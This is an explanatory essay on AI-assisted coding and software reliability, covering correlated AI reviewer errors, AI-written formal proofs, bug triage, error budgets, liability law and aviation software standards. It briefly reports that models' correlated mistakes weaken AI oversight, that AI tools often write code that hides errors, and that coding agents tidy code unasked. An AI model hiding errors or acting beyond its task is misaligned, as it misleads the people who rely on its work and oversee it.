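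Using a different company's model may help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make related errors, especially if they come from the same developer or are individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. None of these papers is about code review, but if two AI reviewers each missed 20% of defects, and their misses were as correlated as those forecasting errors, about 16% of defects would get past both.

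Checks are more likely to miss different bugs if they judge the code in different ways. The wording of the request doesn't affect a fuzzer that detects crashes, and an AI reviewer can flag a questionable rule that all the tests are based on. A team with a fixed budget will therefore usually benefit more from adding a different kind of check than from adding a third AI reviewer.

### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

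A mathematical proof can cover every input at once. To prove something about a program, someone first writes a *model*, a precise description of how the machine runs the program, and a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. The proof then shows, in logical steps, that the program as the model describes it meets the specification. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step.

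This used to be extremely expensive. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that the proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler. (A compiler turns source code into instructions that a chip can run.)

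AI is well suited to writing proofs because the proof checker rejects any invalid step, so the AI can keep trying until the proof passes. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have AI-generated code with a proof than handmade code "with all its artisanal bugs".

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz. The proofs ran to 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library on average (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Nobody needs to read the proofs, because they are checked by software. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it found, some of which had gone unnoticed for years.

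The proofs concern test programs that use the libraries. They show, for instance, that such a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Inputs of just 100 bytes have about 10^241 possible values, so a fuzzer could never try them all, but the proof would fail if any of them caused a memory error. Proof is therefore especially valuable against rarely triggered defects, because its strength doesn't depend on how often a defect is triggered.

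The proofs don't cover inputs above the size limit or parts of a library that the test program doesn't use. The test programs run one task at a time, so the proofs also don't cover bugs in which several tasks interfere with one another. They would not have covered Microsoft's July defect, in which tasks competed for a lock.

The proofs also apply to code compiled for RISC-V, a chip design much less widely used than x86, which is found in most servers and many personal computers. A week later the security company Zellic and its partner V12 announced a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux. They believe it is the first published proof of its kind (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Both projects worked on compiled code, so they did not have to trust the compiler.

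### What a proof leaves open

A program that never crashes may still give wrong answers. Suppose a specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order. A function that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

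A specification can also be wrong. If an agent misreads the shop's rule as "at least $50", it can write code that gives free delivery at $50, a specification that requires this, and a valid proof that the two agree. Neither the proof nor a test based on the same misreading would reveal the mistake. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, choosing the right specification and model becomes the difficult part. They work for a company that sells verification, but they give credit to quick AI-driven attempts. In one, an Anthropic engineer had Opus 5.5 describe one of Anthropic's programs mathematically, which led to 16 pull requests fixing bugs.

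The model of the machine and the proof checker can contain mistakes too. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems for coordinating computers over a network. The bugs were in places such as the specifications, the verification tools and the unverified code that connected the systems to the outside world. None was in the verified protocols, so the proofs had worked, but users could still run into serious failures.

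Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, worries that people can't scrutinize a thousand times as many proofs as thoroughly as they did the earlier ones. Experts used to examine each important verified system for years, and other people built on it and found its weaknesses. Keles suggests that nobody should call software "formally verified" without saying which properties the proof covers and what it assumes. He also points out that some software, such as the parts of an app that should be pleasant to use, has no precise definition of correctness.

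### Whether cheap checking could beat the old human level

The first reason for optimism is that AI review is cheap. For the hypothetical team from the beginning, reviewing all 200 monthly changes would cost about $19. AI raised the number of latent defects that team added each month from 4 to 8.4. If an AI reviewer caught 53% of the 8.4, as Opus 5.5 did at medium effort, 3.9 would remain. If it caught only a third, as in *CR-Bench-v2*, 5.6 would remain. On these figures, one AI reviewer could roughly make up for the lost human reading, but wouldn't clearly reduce defects below the old level.

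Running ten such reviewers would cost $190, still trivial for most companies. But they would miss many of the same defects and raise more false alarms. If each independently rejected 6% of correct changes, 46% of correct changes would get at least one rejection (1 − 0.94^10). Developers who have to dismiss that many false alarms may stop reading rejections carefully.

A better argument is that AI also reduces the work that other checks take. Most teams never used property-based testing, mutation testing or proofs, mainly because they took too much skilled work. An agent can now write the rules, run the tools and investigate the results for every change. These checks differ enough from one another, and from human reading, to catch defects that people have always missed. Well-checked AI-assisted code seems likely to have fewer crashes and memory errors than human code used to, since a machine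 can detect these failures without a description of what the developer wanted.

A human reviewer usually reads a change only once, before release, but a company can use AI to recheck all its code whenever a better model comes out. This is particularly useful against rarely triggered defects, which may go unnoticed for years, giving several generations of models a chance to find them before they are triggered. People still need time to fix the defects, however. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 AI-found vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. Until the others are patched, attackers can search for them in the same public code with similar models.

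The case is much weaker for code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing. Fuzzers and memory-safety proofs don't address such bugs, and agents handle them badly unless somebody describes the problem. Property-based tests and fuller proofs can help if the rules they check are right. A shop's rules for delivery, refunds and discounts might fit on two pages, while the code that implements them takes thousands of lines. People who no longer have time to read the code could still read the two pages, and an owner who knows how the shop works could check them without being a programmer.

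## Why software is released with known bugs

A company would not fix every bug before release even if its checks found them all. Each repair takes a programmer's time, may delay the product and can break something else, so companies fix the bugs that matter most and release the product with the rest still in it. Defenders of AI-assisted coding refer to this practice when they point out that software has always had bugs. The practice works well only under certain conditions, and AI changes several of them.

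### How teams choose which bugs to fix

Programmers call deciding which bugs to fix *triage*. Eric Sink's company, SourceGear, made Vault, a program for storing source code. In *My life as a Code Economist*, Sink (2005) lists four questions he asked about every bug: how bad its effect is, how often it happens, how much work a repair would take, and how likely the repair is to cause new trouble. Severity and frequency determine whether a bug deserves attention. The work and risk of a repair can only lower the bug's priority, because an easy repair is no reason to change code over a bug that hardly matters.

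SourceGear's Vault had a command called Obliterate that permanently deleted files, and it was very slow. Users complained about the speed but seldom needed the command. A rewrite would have taken one developer about a month, and a mistake could have destroyed customers' work, so SourceGear put the rewrite off until the next major version.

How many bugs a team can accept depends on the product. Sink once worked on software that was permanently installed in mobile phones. A serious bug could have ended up in a million phones with no way to repair it, so the team spent most of its time testing and fixing. SourceGear's customers downloaded updates over the internet, which made mistakes much easier to fix. If a team delays a release for a year to improve the product, customers have nothing to use in the meantime.

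*Good Enough*, a post by a Microsoft tester, recommends deciding at the start of a project which kinds of bug the team must fix and which it can postpone, because people later have strong feelings about particular features and bugs. On the tester's team, developers could not write new code while they had high-priority bugs to fix.

As a general rule, a bug is worth fixing only if the fix is worth more than it costs, as Joel Spolsky argued in *Hard-assed Bug Fixin'* (Joel on Software, 2001). Spolsky had just stopped all other work at his company for two weeks to get rid of its roughly 30 known bugs.

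### When a fix adds a bug

In October 2005 SourceGear released Vault 3.1.3, a small update with several bug fixes. One fixed a problem with line endings for Linux and Mac users, who were a small share of SourceGear's customers. The change was short and looked safe, but it stopped users from retrieving certain files. Another change prevented Vault from saving some settings properly. SourceGear had run automated tests, checked the update by hand and used it in-house, but missed both bugs. It released two more updates that week, the second of which undid the line-ending fix.

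Capers Jones estimated that about 7% of repairs contain a new defect, and that the figure has exceeded 20% in very complex, badly structured programs, according to *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011). *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, by Yin, Yuan and colleagues, examined repairs to released versions of four large operating systems and found that at least 15% to 24% were wrong in ways that affected users, including repairs that failed to fix the original bug. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, traced chains of repairs in which the fix for one bug breaks a working feature and the fix for that breaks another.

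A team that knew all the quantities would fix a bug when

harm from the old bug > cost of the repair + chance of a new bug × harm from the new bug

If a fix has a 7% chance of introducing a new bug and the work costs nothing, leaving the original bug alone makes sense only if a new one would do more than 14 times as much harm on average (1 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 14). At 20%, the threshold is five times as much harm. A crash that affects many customers is nearly always worth fixing. But Microsoft's *Watson*, a 2004 post by Chris Pratley of the Office team, describes a smaller bug, a toolbar button that sometimes fails to appear. If a last-minute fix for the button makes the program crash on machines with certain video cards, customers are worse off. The risk is greatest just before release, when testers have no time left to find the new bug.

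### The 63,000 defects in Windows 2000

In February 2000, a few days before Microsoft launched Windows 2000, the journalist Mary Jo Foley reported on a leaked internal memo that mentioned "over 63,000 potential known defects". According to the news story quoted in *Win2000 has 63,000 'defects'* (Gautier, 2000), a Microsoft executive urged developers to clean up their code and asked how many of them would spend $500 on such a product.

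Many people took a memo's figures to mean that Windows 2000 had 63,000 bugs. *63 000 bugs in Windows 2000* (Maunder, 2000) summarised what the press had reported about those figures.

| Category | Number | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| Postponed problems | 21,000 | Real bugs, but also ideas for extra features |
| "BugBug" comments | 27,000 | Programmers' notes about unfinished work or forgotten problems |
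| Potential issues | 65,000 | About 28,000 that were likely to be real problems |

The categories add up to 113,000, not 63,000. Kilgallen, writing in a programmers' forum at the time, mentioned a press report that the 63,000 figure came from a single program that scanned the source code and may have raised many false alarms. If so, it was probably an earlier or rounded count of the 65,000 potential issues. The Register's *Bugs, Gartner and Dell rain on Win2k's parade* (2000) described the second category differently, as 28,000 changes that developers had not made, mostly to code that worked but was inelegant. It called the headline number "severely misleading".

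Kilgallen put the size of Windows 2000 at 40 million lines, so the 28,000 likely problems come to 0.7 per thousand lines. Windows 2000 was ordinary by that measure, since Coverity's scanner found almost exactly the same rate in companies' code thirteen years later.

A product can have thousands of known defects and still satisfy most of its users. Microsoft issued a fix for three critical bugs on the day it launched Windows 2000, according to Directions on Microsoft's *First Windows 2000 Hotfix Released* (2000). One of the bugs could corrupt Word and Excel documents. Microsoft had already fixed one of the three in an older version of Windows, nearly a year before it finished Windows 2000. Even so, a textbook by Abraham Silberschatz and colleagues later called Windows 2000 the most reliable operating system Microsoft had shipped up to then.

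### The argument over "good enough" software

In the 1990s some software specialists openly defended releasing software with known bugs. Bach (1997), in *Good Enough Quality*, called a product good enough if it has sufficient benefits and no critical problems, if the benefits sufficiently outweigh the problems, and if further improvement would do more harm than good in the circumstances. A company fails this test if it releases a product with a harmful bug that it could have repaired cheaply.

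Critics thought managers would use the phrase as an excuse. An article on InformIT argued that software isn't ready to ship "just because it's Friday", and urged developers to ridicule the "pseudo-economic arguments" for releasing it with bugs.

The critics had a point, because the company decides which bugs are acceptable but its customers suffer most of the failures. Software licences also usually limit the compensation those customers can claim. SourceGear had its highest-revenue week ever in the week of its three updates. A company that considers only its own costs will therefore tend to fix too few bugs.

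The industry's threshold proved clearly too low for security. In July 2001 the Code Red worm, a program that spreads by itself, infected about 359,000 computers in under fourteen hours through one bug in Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft had published a fix a month earlier, but many customers had not installed it. In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's employees to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted. His instruction raised the threshold, but Microsoft continued to release software with known bugs.

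### Error budgets

Operators of online services may release changes every day, so they need a limit that applies continuously. Many use an *error budget*, the amount of failure they decide in advance to accept over a period. A target of 99.9% availability leaves an error budget of 43.2 minutes of downtime over 30 days (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016, table in *Site Reliability Engineering*). A target of 99.99% leaves 4.3 minutes.

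*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) shows how Google's engineers apply an error budget to an imaginary game service. The service receives a million requests in four weeks, so a 99.9% success target allows 1,000 failures. Releases go ahead while the service stays within that budget. If it has exceeded the budget over the previous four weeks, the team stops all releases except security fixes and repairs for the most urgent problems. Stopping releases helps because changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages. The team must also investigate in writing any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget.

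Teams don't always follow such rules strictly. A single bad day can use up a month's budget, and Google Cloud (2018) acknowledges that a month without releases may be unacceptable. It recommends at least slowing releases drastically, so that engineers have time to fix the causes.

Error budgets are a useful limit on AI-assisted coding. Suppose that unrelated problems use 300 of the game's 1,000 permitted failures, and that each of ten releases uses another 50 on average, for a total of 800. If AI tools let the team make 30 releases of the same quality, the total would be 1,800, so the team would have to stop before making all 30. To make them all, it would have to cut the average from 50 failures per release to 23.

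But a latent defect uses none of the error budget until something triggers it. The July defect behind the Microsoft 365 outage would have used none for over three months. If the outage had then cut off every user for its full length of almost 24 hours, it would have used up 33 months of the budget allowed by a 99.9% target. A request that returns the wrong price without an error also counts as a success, unless engineers have found a way to recognise wrong prices.

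### What staged release and rollback can catch

In a staged release, engineers first give a change to a small group of machines or users, called a *canary*. They compare its failures with those of the old version, then extend the release or roll it back. Waze, a navigation app, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*).

A canary usually runs for a few hours on a small sample. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* explains that this is enough to notice a fivefold rise in crashes but not subtle changes. If a service with a billion requests a day sends 1% of them to the new version for four hours, the new version handles about 1.7 million requests. In Google Cloud's examples, a service with a 99.9% target normally fails 0.05% of requests. At that rate, the canary would have about 833 failures without any new defect, and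 chance alone would often move that number up or down by about 30.

| How often the new defect causes a failure | Extra failures in the canary | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 requests | 1,667 | Failures triple, and engineers roll the change back |
| 1 in 10,000 | 167 | Engineers probably notice |
| 1 in 100,000 | 17 | Hidden by chance variation |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.7 | Hidden by chance variation |

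After full release, the rarest of these defects would cause 1,000 failures a day, among about 500,000 others. Engineers would notice it only if they sorted failures by cause. Microsoft built a system called Watson to do this for Office by collecting users' crash reports and grouping identical crashes. Pratley reported that a single bug had caused 27% of one application's crashes. There was also a long list of crashes that only one person had ever reported.

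A larger or longer canary finds rarer defects. But a longer one delays the release, and a larger one exposes more users to a bad change, as a Google engineer explained in a talk that New Relic summarises. Some faults don't appear in a small group however long engineers wait. Keleher's *You're already running canary servers* gives the example of a database query that causes no trouble when it runs on 1% of the servers but a great deal when it runs on all of them.

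Rollback has another limit besides the one Microsoft met in November, when the faulty change was already months old. It restores only the program, so if the faulty version has been saving wrong prices in the shop's database, they stay there until someone corrects them.

### Tolerating a bug and not knowing about it

Triage deals only with bugs that somebody has found. Pratley imagines a team of ten developers and one tester. While the tester is on holiday for two weeks, the developers fix every bug on the list. The program then has no known bugs, but only because nobody is looking for them.

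Sink argues that a company can release software with known bugs because it has examined each one and expects no surprises. It can estimate the harm, warn customers and suggest a way around the problem. It can do none of this for an unknown bug, and can only assume that its way of working will leave about as many hidden bugs as before and that they will do about as much damage.

Windows 2000 had bugs of both kinds. Microsoft had apparently considered the 21,000 postponed problems one at a time. In 2026 an AI agent searched a leaked copy of the Windows 2000 source code and matched its findings to 24 publicly recorded vulnerabilities. *From Y2K to Patch Tuesday 2025* (Suiche, 2026) reports that Microsoft had taken between 6 and 25 years to patch four bugs. Unless these were among the postponed problems in 1999, nobody at Microsoft had decided that they were acceptable. The scanner's 65,000 potential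 issues were between the two kinds, because Microsoft knew about them but probably had not checked most of them individually.

The case for triage applies to known bugs, so it doesn't justify merging AI-written code without reading it, which means accepting unknown ones. The decision may still be reasonable, since companies have always accepted unknown bugs in human code. But they had decades of experience with the harm those bugs did, and fffej argues that this experience may no longer be a reliable guide.

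### Whether the bugs stay minor and visible

Unknown bugs in human-written code were tolerable because most were minor, people noticed the failures, and somebody understood the code well enough to repair it quickly. It also helped that different companies' products mostly failed at different times.

There is little sign that AI has made a larger share of bugs serious. Mao and colleagues found about the same density of high-risk warnings in AI-generated and human code, although most of their AI code came from older chatbots. But users are affected by the number of serious bugs rather than the share, and that can rise with the volume of code even if AI makes fewer mistakes per change. In *Superhuman AI coding still makes software worse*, Angel thinks this is fine for disposable programs but not for software that people will have to maintain.

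AI probably helps companies notice crashes but makes wrong results more likely to go unnoticed. An AI system can read every error report and group those with the same cause, including the rare ones at the end of Watson's list that no person had time for. Wrong results are harder to notice because of the oracle problem. AI tools also often write code that hides errors, and rarely used code has fewer users who might complain.

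### Who can repair code that nobody wrote

Using AI can weaken programmers' understanding of the code. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published an experiment in which 52 programmers, most of them junior, learned to use an unfamiliar Python library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a test afterwards, without AI, those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing bugs. Participants who had asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had mainly let it write the code. The experiment measured what people learned from a short exercise, so it is only indirect evidence about teams that maintain a program for years.

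A survey by the research firm Coleman Parkes found that coding agents had moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Undo paid for the survey and sells a tool for finding the causes of failures, so it benefits from this conclusion. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time, though many of the tools they had used are now out of date.

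Repairs are riskier when developers don't understand the code well. Yin and colleagues found that developers who had never worked on the affected files made 27% of the incorrect repairs to operating systems. When AI has written the code, there may be no one on the team who has worked on those files.

Companies had this problem long before AI, because programmers leave or forget how their code works. An AI system can now read an old program and explain it within minutes, which helps when its programmers left years ago. The explanations are usually right, but Leith found that about one in nine of Claude's diagnoses was wrong. During an outage, engineers who don't know the code are less likely to recognise a wrong diagnosis and may spend the first hours repairing the wrong thing.

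AI makes repairing a bug much faster once someone has described it. In Patel and colleagues' tests, agents fixed 91% of the defects described to them. At the company that doubled its output, bug-fixing pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold. But there seems to be no published comparison of how long it takes to repair failures in AI-written and human-written code in real use.

Faster repairs would also shorten only the last part of a bug's life, after someone has reported it. If a typical bug lasts 88 days and only the last five come after the report, as Patel and colleagues' figures suggest, even instant repairs would shorten its life by only about 6%. People still have to check and release each repair, and most of the vulnerabilities Anthropic reported to open-source projects had no known patch by early November 2026.

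AI therefore makes it safer to assume that clearly described bugs in actively maintained programs can be fixed quickly. It does little for bugs nobody has reported, and it makes failures harder to handle when an agent's diagnosis is wrong and no person knows the code.

### Failures that happen together

People can put up with unreliable software partly because it seldom all fails at once. Suppose each of 1,000 companies has a 1% chance of a serious software failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten companies are affected on a typical day and almost never more than thirty, so customers can go elsewhere and specialists are free to help. If every failure instead comes from one shared defect, the average is still ten a day, but all 1,000 companies are affected on one day in 100 and none on the rest.

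Code Red showed that this could happen with human-written code, because so many companies ran the same Microsoft software. AI could reduce that dependence, since a company that can have an agent write a small function in a minute has less reason to use a library that thousands of others use. But the agents at different companies often run on the same few models, and models tend to make similar mistakes, so separately written functions may contain the same bug without anyone knowing they are related. The maintainers of a shared library can publish one repair and warn its users, but if a thousand companies have each generated their own version, there is nobody to send the warning and no list of who needs it.

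Nobody has measured how often this happens in real products. Of the five assumptions, independence is the hardest for a company to check from its own records. A company can use them to count its bugs and time its repairs, but not to find out whether its competitors have the same hidden defect.

### Whether critics hold AI to an unfair standard

Defenders of AI-assisted coding can reply that critics hold AI to a higher standard than human programmers have had to meet. Between 5% and over 30% of human teams' changes cause problems, according to survey data Angel cites from DX, a company that measures developers' work. Human reviewers miss about half of the planted bugs in experiments, and human programmers left serious bugs in OpenSSL for more than twenty years. Few companies have required a proof that their code was correct or checked that a second person understood it.

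The industry's practice of releasing software with known bugs is a good answer to anyone who wants AI-written code to be free of bugs, or who treats each bug in it as a scandal. It is a weaker answer to critics who ask only that users not suffer more failures than before. Human-written code met that standard, but an AI that makes half as many mistakes per change will fall short of it if it makes ten times as many changes and the checks catch no larger share of the mistakes.

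Defenders could reasonably object that the total number of bugs is also the wrong measure. If people get ten times as much useful software with five times as many bugs, they may well be better off, just as drivers accept more breakdowns in total when they travel much further. That depends on whether people use the extra software. So far, Demirer and colleagues have found many more new apps but no rise in their total early use. There are no comparable figures for companies' internal software, where much of the benefit may be.

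Companies usually give a new programmer small tasks and careful reviews at first, then relax as the programmer builds a track record. Treating an AI model the same way would hold it to the human standard. But AI companies release new models every few months, so a team may switch to the next model before rare bugs have had time to appear in the code the last one wrote.

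## Where the law and safety standards demand more

Software companies can mostly decide which bugs to leave in their products, because the law seldom makes them pay for the damage. Aircraft and medical device makers have much less freedom, and the European Union is now tightening the rules for ordinary software too. How strict the rules are depends mainly on how much harm a failure could do, and hardly at all on the number of bugs.

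### How licences pass the cost to users

Most software licences protect the company in two ways. A *warranty disclaimer* withdraws any promise that the program will work properly, and a *limitation of liability* caps what the company will pay if it doesn't. The MIT licence, which many open-source projects use, offers software "as is" and excludes all liability. Microsoft's consumer agreement limits damages to one month's fee, or $10 if the service is free.

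In the United States, most of the law on such clauses comes from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that nearly every state has adopted. It covers goods, and courts have often applied it to packaged software. A merchant who sells goods automatically promises that they are fit for their ordinary purpose. The merchant can withdraw this promise, but a written disclaimer must be easy to notice, which is why licences often print it in capital letters. The merchant may also refuse to pay for knock-on losses, such as lost profits, unless a court finds the refusal extremely unfair. Courts presume this when a consumer product has injured someone.

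Business customers get much less protection. In 1993 the construction company M.A. Mortenson used Timberline's software to calculate a bid for work at a Seattle hospital. A bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers, but not to Mortenson. In 2000 Washington's Supreme Court upheld the licence, which limited damages to the price of the software, so Mortenson bore almost the whole loss.

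A contract can't always shield a software company from liability for defects. Some states, including Massachusetts, don't let companies disclaim the basic promise of quality for consumer goods, and in many states a contract can't excuse gross negligence. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and Delta Air Lines put its losses at $500 million. CrowdStrike argued that its contract limited what it owed, but in May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a claim for gross negligence. Delta's main complaint was that CrowdStrike had not properly tested the update before sending it to everyone.

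Someone who is injured can also sue without relying on a contract. Suing over a dangerous design is easier if the software counts as a "product", but American courts disagree about whether it does. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed such claims to proceed against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI. If software isn't treated as a product, the injured person usually has to prove that the company was careless. The company can't win simply by showing that it did what everyone else does. In 1932 an appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios that would have warned the crews of a storm, even though most tugs had none.

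"All software has bugs" is not a complete defence for a company whose software hurts someone. If an AI review costing a few cents would have caught the bug, a court might decide that a careful company would have run it. This is speculative, because no court seems to have ruled on the question.

### What the EU will make software companies pay for

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. An injured person doesn't have to prove the company was careless. The new rules cover products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

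In the directive, unlike in programming, a product is "defective" if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A single dangerous bug may therefore make a program defective, while harmless bugs do not, however many there are.

Under the directive, people can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use for work. Companies can't claim, and nobody can claim for purely financial losses, so the directive wouldn't help businesses that lost a day's email in the Microsoft outage, or a shop's customers who paid the wrong delivery charge. Someone whose photo app destroyed family pictures could claim the cost of restoring them, but probably not if a free backup existed.

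The manufacturer is liable, and so is any company that puts its own name on the product. If a faulty component caused the damage, the victim can also claim from the component's maker. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer. Volunteers who write open-source code outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds their code into its product is liable for it.

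The victim must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. However, courts can order the company to hand over evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. If the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. This should help victims of rarely triggered bugs, who could seldom reproduce the failure in court. The company can still try to disprove the claim.

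A licence can't exclude or cap this liability. A company can normally avoid it by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect came from an update under its control or from a missing safety update. It remains fully liable even if an attacker exploited the defect. A court may reduce the payment if the victim carelessly failed to install an update.

Companies with rare bugs will probably rely most on the *development risk defence*. A company must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, whatever the company itself knew. If it keeps updating the software, the relevant period can run for years after release. AI bug-finding should therefore weaken this defence. A bug that was practically impossible to find in 2024 may be easy to find in 2026. EU countries may also remove the defence for particular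 kinds of product.

Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A bug that stays hidden as long as the one AI found in OpenBSD after 27 years could therefore surface after liability has ended. A new ten-year period starts when a major update changes the product's purpose and risks, but an ordinary bug fix doesn't start one.

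An EU directive binds companies only through national law. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Germany had passed its implementing law in October, but Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

The victim has the same claim whether a person or an AI wrote the code. A company can't avoid liability by proving that it reviewed the code carefully, or by blaming the AI tool. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is likewise liable for harm to people, though not for money the agent loses. The supplier of a coding tool is probably not liable to the victim, because the tool isn't part of the finished product, but courts haven't decided this yet. The company that used the tool could try to recover its costs from the supplier, but would face the disclaimers in the supplier's contract.

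The European Commission withdrew a proposal for separate AI liability rules in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that EU lawmakers were divided in October 2026 over whether to revive the idea.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) deals with security flaws before they hurt anyone. It covers most software and hardware that connects to other devices or networks, but not medical devices, cars or certified aviation products, which have their own rules.

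The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send details within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents, but the final report is due within a month. These duties also cover products that were already on sale.

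The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* confirms that the main duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to assess security risks, test regularly, keep a list of the components they use and repair vulnerabilities without delay. They must do this for at least five years, unless people are likely to stop using the product sooner. The text adopted by the European Parliament and Council allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the main rules.

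Products must also go on the market without "known exploitable vulnerabilities", so a company can no longer release a product with such a flaw and plan to fix it later. Unknown flaws don't break this rule, which could give companies a reason not to look for them, but the duty to test regularly should prevent that. As AI makes flaws easier to find, companies will know about more of them and have to fix more before release. The Act does little about bugs that have nothing to do with security, such as one that shows a wrong price.

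Here too, the manufacturer has the same duties whoever wrote the code. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) warns that flaws in AI-written code could lead an outside examiner to delay or refuse certification under EU product rules. But the Cyber Resilience Act lets manufacturers of most ordinary products do their own assessment.

### How aviation checks its software

Aviation authorities ask how a company wrote its software even if the software has never failed. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the American organisation RTCA published in 2011 and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts as a way to meet its rules. Engineers first work out the worst thing that could happen if a system failed. This determines the software's level, which sets how many *objectives* the manufacturer must meet. One objective is to show that the tests cover every requirement.

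| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit on the system's failures, per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 1 in a billion | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, such as a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, such as much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor, such as a change of route | No strict limit | 26 | 2 |
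| E | None | None | 0 | 0 |

An independent check is one done by someone other than the author. Engineers also have to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it, and trace the code and tests back to the requirements. They must remove or justify any code that has no requirement behind it. A coding agent that tidies up other parts of a program without being asked would therefore create extra work.

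Engineers write the tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code the tests have exercised. At Level A, they must show that every condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a system allows reverse thrust if there is weight on the wheels and the wheels are turning, or if a mechanic has switched on a test mode. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough. In the first, there is weight on the wheels, the wheels are turning and test mode is off, so the system must allow reverse thrust. In the second and third, either the weight or the wheel rotation is missing, so the system must block it. The fourth has weight but no rotation, with test mode on, and the system must allow reverse thrust again.

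If a programmer forgot to check whether the wheels were turning, one of these tests would fail. All four would pass if the requirement itself was wrong, for instance if reverse thrust should also depend on the aircraft's speed.

### Why aircraft code has no failure rate of its own

The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours applies to a whole system, such as the flight controls. For hardware, engineers can estimate the risk from records of how often parts wear out and from the number of backups on board. DO-178C doesn't require a failure rate for the software, because engineers couldn't show by testing that the rate was that low.

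A single system running day and night would take about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours. By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years, to be 95% confident of meeting the target. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would complete those three billion hours in a century, if nobody changed the software in the meantime.

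The standard therefore relies on careful work instead of a measured result. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft due to a failure of software certified under DO-178. That impressive record depends on what counts as a software failure. In 2018 and 2019, software that correctly followed dangerous requirements repeatedly pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft because of wrong readings from a single sensor. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

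Rarely triggered bugs also get through. In 2015 the FAA warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its AC electrical power if its generator controllers stayed on for 248 days. A counter in their software would overflow, and controllers that started together would shut down together, so the spares would not help. Boeing found the bug in a laboratory test. Until a software update was ready, airlines had to switch the power off and on again at least every 120 days.

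Aviation also keeps strict records of which software version each aircraft runs. In November 2025 Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data in about 6,000 of its A320-family jets. Airlines returned most of them to an earlier version within days.

### How medical device makers classify software

Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to at least six patients, some of whom died. One of its bugs appeared only when an operator corrected the settings within about eight seconds. Older models had hardware that would have blocked the beam, but the manufacturer left it out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, reported in 1993 that the manufacturer had estimated the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying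 the number.

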